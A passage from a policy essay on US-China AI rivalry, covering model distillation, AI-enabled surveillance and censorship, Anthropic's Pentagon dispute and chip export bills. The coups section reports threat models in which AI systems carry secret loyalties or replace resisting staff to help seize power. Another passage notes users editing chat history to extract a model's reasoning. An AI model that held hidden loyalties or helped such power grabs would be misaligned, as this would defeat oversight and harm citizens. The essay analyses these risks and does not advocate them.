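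At Lambert's rate, the 200 million exchanges alleged in September would come to between two and five trillion tokens, at least 100 times as much as Olmo 3's set. The News International says Anthropic "intercepted" these exchanges, so the developers may not have received all the answers. But distillation in 2026 was evidently on a much larger scale than Lambert knew about in February.

Lambert's other argument depends less on the numbers. The best models now owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to make its own attempts at tasks. Generating those attempts uses most of the compute, and another company's model can't do it for the student. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also uses distillation, agrees that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big improvements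 come from reinforcement learning. A good starting point still helps, because a model that never succeeds at a task gets no rewards to learn from, but a developer can't reach the frontier by copying answers alone.

DeepSeek is the best evidence for Lambert's view. It accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, yet two months later it released V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested. Unless DeepSeek got much more from OpenAI's models or from accounts Anthropic didn't find, distillation can't explain much of V4 Pro's ability.

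The best evidence for Anthropic's position is that two Chinese developers reportedly slowed down when distillation became harder, which would not have happened if they had gained little from it. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

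Even this evidence is ambiguous, because new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November and threaten the same models. A company that is behind schedule may also blame American safeguards for delays its own engineers caused.

The changes in the gap since 2023 don't settle how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The American lead shrank to about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model OpenAI accused it of training on the reasoning of OpenAI's models. But the lead grew to 9 points by that November, when, according to the US government, the distillation campaigns were already under way. SCSP, which wants Washington to act against distillation, concedes that "convergence does not establish causation".

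The only estimate in months comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who thought a complete cut-off could increase a three-to-six-month lag to nine months. That would mean distillation shortens their lag by three to six months. They presumably know their own training better than outsiders do, but the figure is second-hand, and they were guessing about something that hadn't happened. If DeepSeek distils as little as Anthropic's February count suggests, other Chinese developers might lose more time.

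If the estimate is right, it partly supports both sides. Distillation could account for up to two thirds of the difference between where Chinese models are and where they would be without it. But even if distillation ended completely, the American lead would be less than 12 months, the low end of Anthropic's range.

### Talent, efficiency and published research

Lambert thinks Chinese and American companies have about equally good researchers. Chinese developers' open publications show that they run reinforcement learning very well despite having fewer chips. This skill matters more than it used to, because reinforcement learning is the part of training that distillation helps with least.

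Efficiency also explains some of the closeness. CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. Z.ai says the new design of GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, lets it match models with two to three trillion. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers are far more efficient than American ones. He thinks they are slightly more efficient because they have to be, and that they look closer to American developers than they are because they work harder at benchmarks.

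Methods also spread through published research and engineers who change jobs, without anyone copying a model's answers. Just knowing that a method works helps competitors find it. Cloutier and colleagues expect that every breakthrough will leak eventually and that distillation only speeds this up.

These explanations overlap with distillation. Choosing the right prompts takes talent, and Lambert notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse. He suspects that Chinese developers have become especially good at distillation because they are short of chips. A developer without enough compute to generate its own training data can in effect use another company's compute. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could weaken the chip controls in this way.

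Compute alone would explain a lag of about eight months, provided Chinese developers' methods are as good as American ones. They would need some further advantage to achieve the shorter lags of two to four months that analysts found in the autumn. That advantage could be distillation. Another possibility is that Chinese developers put more of their compute into a few important models.

### What Chinese developers would do without it

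Chinese developers could replace much of what they now get from Claude. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* points out that China has plenty of experts who could write training data, and suggests that developers prefer distillation because it is far cheaper and less trouble than managing people. ByteDance and other big technology companies also have valuable data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* therefore predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers, such as Moonshot, more than the big companies.

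Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, has suggested that some distillation may be good for America. If Chinese developers rely on copying, they may never learn the skills they would need to take the lead, whereas cutting them off would force them to learn. Opponents of the chip controls make the same argument about Huawei. The argument is more speculative for distillation, because the developers that distil are evidently also learning to do reinforcement learning well. Lambert adds that a model can outperform the one it was distilled from. A version of Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, and he thinks this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

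How much China depends on American models also affects Amodei's proposal that American companies slow down. In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should ask how big the gap would be if America slowed. They separate the abilities that Chinese developers build with their own compute, talent and data from those they derive from the US, including through distillation. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so progress on the derived abilities would also slow, but progress on the abilities they build themselves would not.

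Anthropic's view of distillation therefore makes slowing down look safer. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying American models, an American pause would slow them too, and the US would lose little of its lead. But if Lambert is right that they keep up mainly through their own work, they would continue to close the gap during a pause, even without distilling American models.

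## Whether leadership in AI decides the spread of automated repression

Anthropic's moral reason for wanting China to stay behind in AI is that AI could let governments repress people far more thoroughly than they can today. It thinks this danger is greatest if the Chinese Communist Party leads. There is good evidence that AI helps governments repress people, but it is much less clear that they need the best AI for this, because police can already do a lot with models that are years old.

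### The argument about human enforcers

Spelled out, Anthropic's argument that AI could replace human enforcers has four steps:

1. A government that represses its people needs many others to watch them, sort through the information, make arrests and use force.
2. These enforcers cost money and miss things. Some of them also refuse orders or change sides, so a ruler can't ask too much of them.
3. AI systems could do more and more of this work, and would do what their owners had trained them to do.
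4. The country with the best AI could therefore repress its own people most effectively, and could sell the means to other governments.

The third step can hold even though AI can refuse requests. Claude refuses some because Anthropic trained it to, but a government that controls its own model can train it to obey. This is one reason Anthropic cares who builds the most capable systems. Amodei made a similar point about weapons in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he warned that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to object to.

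The fourth step could be wrong even if the first three are right. If the AI that a police state needs is cheap and easy to get, it matters less which country has the most advanced AI.

### What surveillance AI does in China

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which reportedly links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and continuously checks their behaviour for supposed signs of instability. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), the authorities sometimes intervene based on uncertain probabilities. Another Chinese programme, Sharp Eyes, combines surveillance cameras, number-plate readers and mapping software.

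Chinese officials have also exaggerated what their technology can do. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) noted that the police's smart glasses could identify someone only if the person stood still for several seconds. Some of this early "automated" repression still took a lot of human labour. Cities displayed jaywalkers' faces on billboards, for example, but people had found those faces by sifting through photographs.

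The best evidence on whether the technology works comes from the economics paper *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). It matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial recognition companies.

They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an area smaller than a province) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter, and also bought more cameras.

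It is harder to tell whether the purchases prevent unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. To get around this, the economists predicted unrest in each prefecture from local weather and from whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether weather that usually brings unrest had less effect where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

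A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half, though cameras alone did not reduce the effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to some places being better governed. The estimate is imprecise, however, and in two of the four versions of the main test it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

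The study also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrolling. This supports Anthropic's claim that AI can replace some of the people who carry out surveillance. It is weaker evidence about people who refuse orders, because the police still needed officers to make arrests and break up protests. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

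### Censorship inside language models

Chinese law forbids online content that "incites subversion of state power", and Chinese developers must make their models comply. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to discuss a subject, from "soft" censorship, in which it gives an evasive answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examines the shift from hard to soft censorship in models that interpret images, using some pictures that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. Soft censorship may be more effective, because users are less likely to notice that a smooth answer leaves something out.

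This censorship can spread without any government buying it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research showing that DeepSeek's R1 censored its answers in several languages, and that models distilled from it inherited the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this danger "censorship leakage". If a school in Kenya builds a tutor on a Chinese open model, its pupils may get Beijing's account of Taiwan even though nobody in Kenya chose it.

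If such models became the world's default, Chinese success in AI would spread a mild form of information control. But a skilled developer can remove the censorship fairly easily when a model's weights are public, as Perplexity did with R1. Models with public weights are also the ones that spread most easily.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

China also exports the tools its police use. After anti-government protests, Uganda's government used Huawei's facial recognition to crack down on dissent and looked into linking it to tax and immigration data, according to a news report summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

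In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China made the most sales (250), followed by the United States (215). Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their purchases of other advanced technology would predict. They were especially likely to buy it from China, and they bought more from China in years of unrest. American sales did not favour autocracies in this way after the economists adjusted for other trade.

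| Average number of deals per buying country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

On these averages, China accounted for only about a quarter of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies. Companies in other countries, including the US, made the rest. One American company announced its deal with Kuwait in a press release. Counting deals may understate China's role, since contracts can range in size from a single bridge to a whole city. But an autocrat who couldn't buy from China would evidently have had other sellers.

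China's strength in this market comes partly from sales to its own police. In the 2023 study, companies that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, some of it for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting.

Anthropic is right that repression inside China helps spread surveillance technology abroad. But the Chinese companies that sell it benefit from the security agencies' money and data, and they would still have both if the United States led in frontier models.

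### Whether repression needs the best models

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He calls the argument from a Chinese lead to military danger an "incomplete link chain". The same questions are useful for judging whether a Chinese lead would spread automated repression.

Much of what a police state wants from AI no longer requires frontier systems. The Chinese facial recognition in the economists' study predates ChatGPT. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* points out that widely available language models can already sort texts by subject, pick out names, map social networks and judge the mood of a message. It adds that states already use such abilities for surveillance. Iranian agencies, for example, have used software to estimate public attitudes.

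An American lead of 12 to 24 months wouldn't prevent these kinds of automated repression, but it would delay improvements to them. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, China in 2028 would still have models about as good as the best American ones of 2026 or 2027, which is more than enough to read people's messages. Other autocracies could download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier.

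Anthropic's best answer is that frontier AI would make repression cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated. Better models might also do things that current ones can't. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes four tools that worry him:

| Task | What governments mostly rely on now | What Amodei fears from powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding opponents | Cameras, informers and software that sorts messages | A list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so |
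| Shaping opinion | Censorship and mass propaganda | An AI agent that knows someone for years and gradually changes their views |
| Using force | Police and soldiers | Millions of armed drones, enough to follow every citizen |
| Planning | Human advisers | A "virtual Bismarck" that works out strategy |

Drones would do the most to remove the need for human enforcers, because they could replace the people who use force as well as those who carry out surveillance. But making them takes factories and a good model, so a lead in models would be less decisive for drones.

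Chips matter most to the argument about scale. A rough calculation, with made-up but plausible numbers, shows how much compute it might take to monitor everyone in China:

- Suppose 1.4 billion people each speak and write 20,000 tokens a day, or about 15,000 words. That is 28 trillion tokens.
- A fairly small model that uses 30 billion parameters per token does about 60 billion calculations to read each one.
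- An H100 running at a third of its top speed does about 6 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day. Reading everything would therefore take about 29,000 H100s.

That is 1% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers can use. If the police wanted a model ten times as large that also wrote ten tokens of reasoning for every token it read, they would need 110 times as much compute, or about 3.2 million H100s, which is more than China has.

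So the chip controls could stop Beijing from using a frontier model to analyze every citizen in depth. But the police could use the small model to screen everyone and the large one to examine the most suspicious 1%. Running both would take about 61,000 H100s. The calculation leaves out the computing power needed to record and transcribe speech, and the extra needed because models generate text less efficiently than they read it, but a government that cared enough could afford even several times as many chips.

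The police would then have too few officers to question and arrest 1% of the population, or 14 million people, until machines could do that work too.

Anthropic also says that if American AI systems spread around the world instead of Chinese ones, authoritarian states would find it harder to use AI to violate people's rights. It doesn't explain how, but a company that runs a closed model for its customers can refuse requests and cut off a police force that misuses it. Nobody can do that to a government running an open model on its own servers.

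This is a good reason to prefer that repressive governments depend on closed models from companies that would refuse to help them, but a weaker reason to promote American AI in general. American companies have also sold surveillance systems abroad, and the paper doesn't say that buyers should have to respect civil liberties. Amodei came closer to such a requirement a few weeks later in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

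### Ding's charge of a false choice

In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding accuses Anthropic of offering only two futures, one in which America leads and AI is democratic and one in which authoritarian AI rules. Ding takes AI surveillance seriously and has written about it for years, but he calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to repression becoming entrenched around the world. He thinks Anthropic is repeating, in reverse, the mistake of people who expected the internet to make countries democratic.

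Ding quotes the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller. They argue that the internet did not liberate China, Russia and Iran, and that an internet designed around state control should be no more likely to increase repression by governments that haven't already embraced authoritarianism.

Huawei proposed New IP, a new basic protocol for the internet, to a United Nations agency. Critics said it would build tracking and a "shut up command" into the network. Mueller and Yoo (2023), in *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?*, replied that China already censors and monitors the internet very effectively without a new protocol, by licensing websites, controlling international gateways, holding companies liable for what users post, and making users register under their real names. They thought it just as plausible that Huawei wanted to sell equipment for factories and other industrial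 networks.

Their argument is a useful warning, but it applies only partly to AI. A protocol is a set of technical rules that a government would still have to turn into a system of control, whereas a facial recognition contract delivers a system that the police can start using, and often includes cameras and training.

Trade data help show where Yoo and Mueller are right. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the quality of elections in strong democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI. In weak democracies and autocracies, imports during unrest were associated with a broader decline in political institutions. The technology didn't necessarily cause this, since a leader who wants to stay in power may both buy cameras and weaken the courts.

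Chinese technology probably doesn't make governments want to repress people, but it may help those that already want to. Weak democracies are the most worrying case, because a leader there may be tempted by repression but unsure they can carry it out. Ding is right that Anthropic's two scenarios leave out some likely futures. America could lead by two years while dozens of governments used older models against their own people. Or China could catch up while most of the countries buying its technology stayed about as free as they are now.

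Another question is what an American lead would do for people in China. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is internal to a country, and that Americans should ask whether China is aggressive abroad. That is a fair point about American security, but it isn't a reason for people elsewhere to ignore what happens to Uyghurs.

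It is less clear how an American lead would help people living under autocracies. Amodei writes that a dominant coalition of democracies could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but this might well convince Beijing that it needs more surveillance. His more promising idea is an international taboo that would treat the worst uses of AI surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. A lead might give democracies more influence over such a rule, if they were willing to follow it themselves.

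### Surveillance by democracies

Democracies already use some of the same technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on material about both the British police's live facial recognition and surveillance in Xinjiang. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites reports that the Israeli military uses facial recognition to identify people at checkpoints and in drone footage from Gaza. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods developers use to make models behave well can also make them repeat a government's views. It lists attempts at political control in Vietnam, Russia, Iran and elsewhere, and says that the Trump administration has pressed American companies to change their models to suit its agenda.

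People in democracies can usually sue, publish what they find and vote governments out, so none of this is equivalent to Xinjiang. Amodei worries that AI could weaken these protections. Democracies have rules to stop their armies and intelligence services from turning on the public, but the rules work partly because such an operation would need many people to cooperate, and AI tools need very few people to operate them. He thinks some democracies are already letting their safeguards erode.

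He proposes that democracies use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, because a democracy might need them against an invader. Above all, he fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

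American law wouldn't necessarily stop such abuses. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation held in public. This would once have been fairly harmless because nobody could listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out each speaker's loyalties. The government can also buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk.

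In June Amodei asked for new laws to close that loophole and ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He suggested giving judges or a legal panel an "off switch" for such weapons. He also wanted anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When Anthropic published the paper in May 2026, it was already in a dispute with the US government over limits on the military's use of Claude. It had allowed military use except for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use, and a $200 million contract collapsed, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March 2026.

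The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions created unacceptable uncertainty for its operations (Mills, 2026, *Judge Blocks Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic Over AI Use*). This is a reasonable concern, because a military needs to know that its software will work when it is needed. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument. Anthropic wants elected governments to be responsible for the rules on AI, but it refused to let an elected government decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

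Amodei's points about the law are the best reply. If bulk analysis of purchased data is legal, then permitting every lawful use means permitting a kind of mass surveillance. A company that thinks the law is out of date can decline to take part while it asks legislators to change it.

On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic, calling the Pentagon's measures "illegal and baseless" and finding that they were unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under the ruling, the Pentagon may stop using Claude if it dislikes Anthropic's terms, but it may not punish the company by ordering other agencies to cut ties or by forbidding military contractors to do unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

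A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). That court doesn't hear appeals from California, so this was a separate case and did not overturn Lin's ruling. But Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the decision as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon because it upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts.

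The dispute partly supports both sides of the argument about democracies. Anthropic could refuse the government's demands, criticise it publicly and win in one court, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same. But the government punished Anthropic severely for refusing, and the Pentagon can still buy AI from a company with fewer objections. One company's terms of service are therefore weak protection against domestic surveillance, even if that company leads the world in AI.

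### AI and seizures of power

A democracy with very powerful AI might also stop being one. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers how a small group, or even one person, could use AI better than the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking to take over a country. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to try, and thinks they could succeed even in an established democracy. It gives three reasons:

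- Leaders could replace staff who might resist with AI workers that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that others trust, and it would be hard to detect.
- A few people could get exclusive access to abilities that would help them take power.

The first reason extends Anthropic's argument about human enforcers to any government or company. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups fail because those people don't. Amodei accepts much of this, and wrote in June that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

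Forethought recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing the most advanced systems with several independent groups, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. An American lead is compatible with these measures but doesn't bring them about. If someone in Washington or at a leading American company tried to seize power with AI that was a year or two ahead, rivals abroad would have no comparable AI to resist with.

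## The three policy requests and what Washington has done

By 5 December 2026 the US had brought into force one large part of what Anthropic requested in May, a rule limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Congress was close to passing tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. On distillation, the government had issued warnings and accusations but no new penalties. Its programme for exporting American AI began before the paper was published, and some US security rules were hindering it.

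### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

American export law regulates what happens to goods. It covers sending a chip abroad, moving it from one foreign country to another, and handing it to someone else within a foreign country. When a Malaysian data centre buys Nvidia chips and rents time on them to a company in Beijing, the chips stay in Malaysia while the customer sends in data and gets results back.

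Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). His Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to remote access. The House has passed the bill, but it is not law.

The administration acted without waiting for the bill. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, effective three days later, that restricts remote access by controlling the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who sells or moves advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.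 Switching chips to this use after delivery also requires a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS has used for chips since 2023. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad. To keep all of that without a licence, they would need to spread it over more than 1,300 unconnected sites.

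That would not work for training a large model, which needs many chips working closely together. It would be less of a problem for inference, because separate sites can serve different users. SemiAnalysis similarly expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The rule has other gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so ByteDance could presumably keep using foreign chips to choose videos for TikTok. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions", which is a greater threat to a company that wants more chips than to one that already has enough. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer authority over such cases. Morrison Foerster calls some of the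 rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal "contestable".

BIS also now requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties including import restrictions, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Chip factories will find it harder to show that advanced chips they make for certain foreign designers are not restricted.

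John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a sign that America was serious about closing loopholes. The rule is already binding, but it is "interim final", so BIS could still change it after public comments close in January.

### The bills on chips and chipmaking equipment

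Congress has been considering four main bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export law to renting chips through the cloud | Passed the House |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported AI chips are | Passed committee 42–0 in March; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and press allies to do the same | Passed committee 36–8 in April; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
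| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and let Congress block other licences | Passed committee early in the year; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |

The defence bill is the National Defense Authorization Act. Lawmakers like to attach other bills to it because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. In July Senate leaders put the last three bills in the table into a package of amendments. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Both houses still had to pass the final text, and President Trump had to sign it.

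A similar effort, the GAIN AI Act, failed a year earlier. It would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of that year's defence bill (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Nvidia then lobbied against it with the White House's support, and Congress dropped it from the final version.

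The AI OVERWATCH Act is a response to the January rule that made H200 sales possible, according to Lawfare. The US already refuses by default to license Blackwell chips for China, so the bill's ban on selling them would mainly stop the president from offering them in a trade deal. For other advanced chips, including the H200, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. The ban was originally set at two years, but Senator Banks's office (2026) circulated a report in July that the Senate version had cut it to 18 months. If Trump signed the bill this month, the ban would expire in mid-2028, the year of Anthropic's scenarios. Congress would then have to renew it at the time Anthropic thinks it would matter most.

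The Chip Security Act would work slowly too. The version the committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose among several mechanisms, such as software that checks a chip's location or "periodic" inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman has no legal training but sensibly notes that a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can put the chips back for the day.

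Semiconductor companies publicly opposed the tracking requirement, but Nvidia privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it was technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require many of its cloud customers outside the US to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. China can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, but it has many older ones, which need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. Without servicing, they would gradually produce fewer usable chips. Anthropic's paper named servicing as one of the loopholes to close. Negotiators have since softened the bill's ban on servicing restricted machines in China. Companies such as ASML, the Dutch lithography manufacturer, would instead need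 permission from the Commerce Department, and the effect would depend on how often the department granted it.

Washington needs its allies for this because American companies account for only 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and European and Japanese companies for 24% each, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions. The Dutch government has a reason to resist, since ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

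Anthropic also asked for bigger enforcement budgets. Congress had already raised BIS's budget from about $191 million to about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year. That is a small sum for a bureau that has to police chip sales worldwide. The servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than ten times as much. The American Action Forum thinks enforcers still can't track AI chips at scale. The Chip Security Act would give them more information to follow up.

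### Who lobbied for and against the bills

The bills have supporters on the left and right. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, the Republican who championed the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, back all three bills due to be added to the defence bill, as does the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders calling the bills "urgently needed", Semafor reported. The White House still opposed the bills at that point.

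Much of the technology industry was also against them. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that Congress should leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming American chip companies. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The American Action Forum expects controls to delay China's progress without stopping it, much as Western controls on technology exports did with the Soviet bloc. Anthropic could accept that, since it wants a delay of one to two years.

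Nvidia's position weakened in November, when Huang resigned as chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. He was back in the job by 3 December, when he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but said Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Banks complained that Huang was now claiming to support his bill after Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it the year before.

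The senators also blamed the government. In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Warren said one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that". The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### What Washington has done about distillation

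Anthropic's second request was for help stopping Chinese developers from copying its models. It praised the House Foreign Affairs Committee's unanimous approval of a bill, H.R. 8283, and a memo on distillation attacks from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The memo showed White House support for the complaint, but the office advises the president and cannot make export rules or prosecute anyone.

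The bill had got no further by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Leaders have agreed to add three other bills to the defence bill, so this one looks less likely than those to pass this year.

Hansen also wanted the government to add the Chinese developers involved to the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before sending them controlled goods or technology. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government had not done this as of mid-October and had no comprehensive policy on distillation. The security agencies' advisory in September named six companies but did not punish them. The criminal cases that Anthropic's paper cites concern smuggled servers.

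In the meantime, American developers have mostly had to protect themselves. Zhou reports that Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history, which some had done to get Claude to reveal more of its reasoning. Anthropic also wants the government to make it easier for developers to share what they know about attackers. This would help because an attacker whose accounts are shut down by one company can switch to another's models, as Moonshot reportedly did with Google's and Meta's. But competition law makes competing developers cautious about agreeing on whom to serve.

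### Whether distillation is already illegal

Anthropic suggested that Congress clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which implies that current law is unclear. An American developer could try at least four kinds of legal claim, but each has a weakness.

The simplest legal claim is breach of contract, since the terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing one. But Anthropic would have to prove who was behind thousands of false accounts and how much it lost, then collect the money from a company in China. Courts may also reject a contract claim that looks too much like a copyright claim. In 2024, partly for this reason, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against a company that had copied X users' posts.

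Copyright is probably the least promising option. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a picture made by an AI system, so there may be no copyright in Claude's answers. Even if there is, Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights Anthropic has in those answers. A copyright claim would also be awkward for Anthropic, which persuaded a judge that training a model on other people's books was fair use.

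Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. But Anthropic shows Claude's answers to anyone who pays, and the law expressly permits reverse engineering. It does forbid getting secrets by misrepresentation, which could include opening accounts under false names. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A court might treat taking millions of answers from Claude the same way.

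The main computer-fraud law bans access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to see information don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That seems to protect a paying customer who ignores the terms of service, but it gives less protection to a developer that comes back under another name after Anthropic has banned it. Anthropic's refusal since 2025 to serve Chinese-owned companies should therefore strengthen its case.

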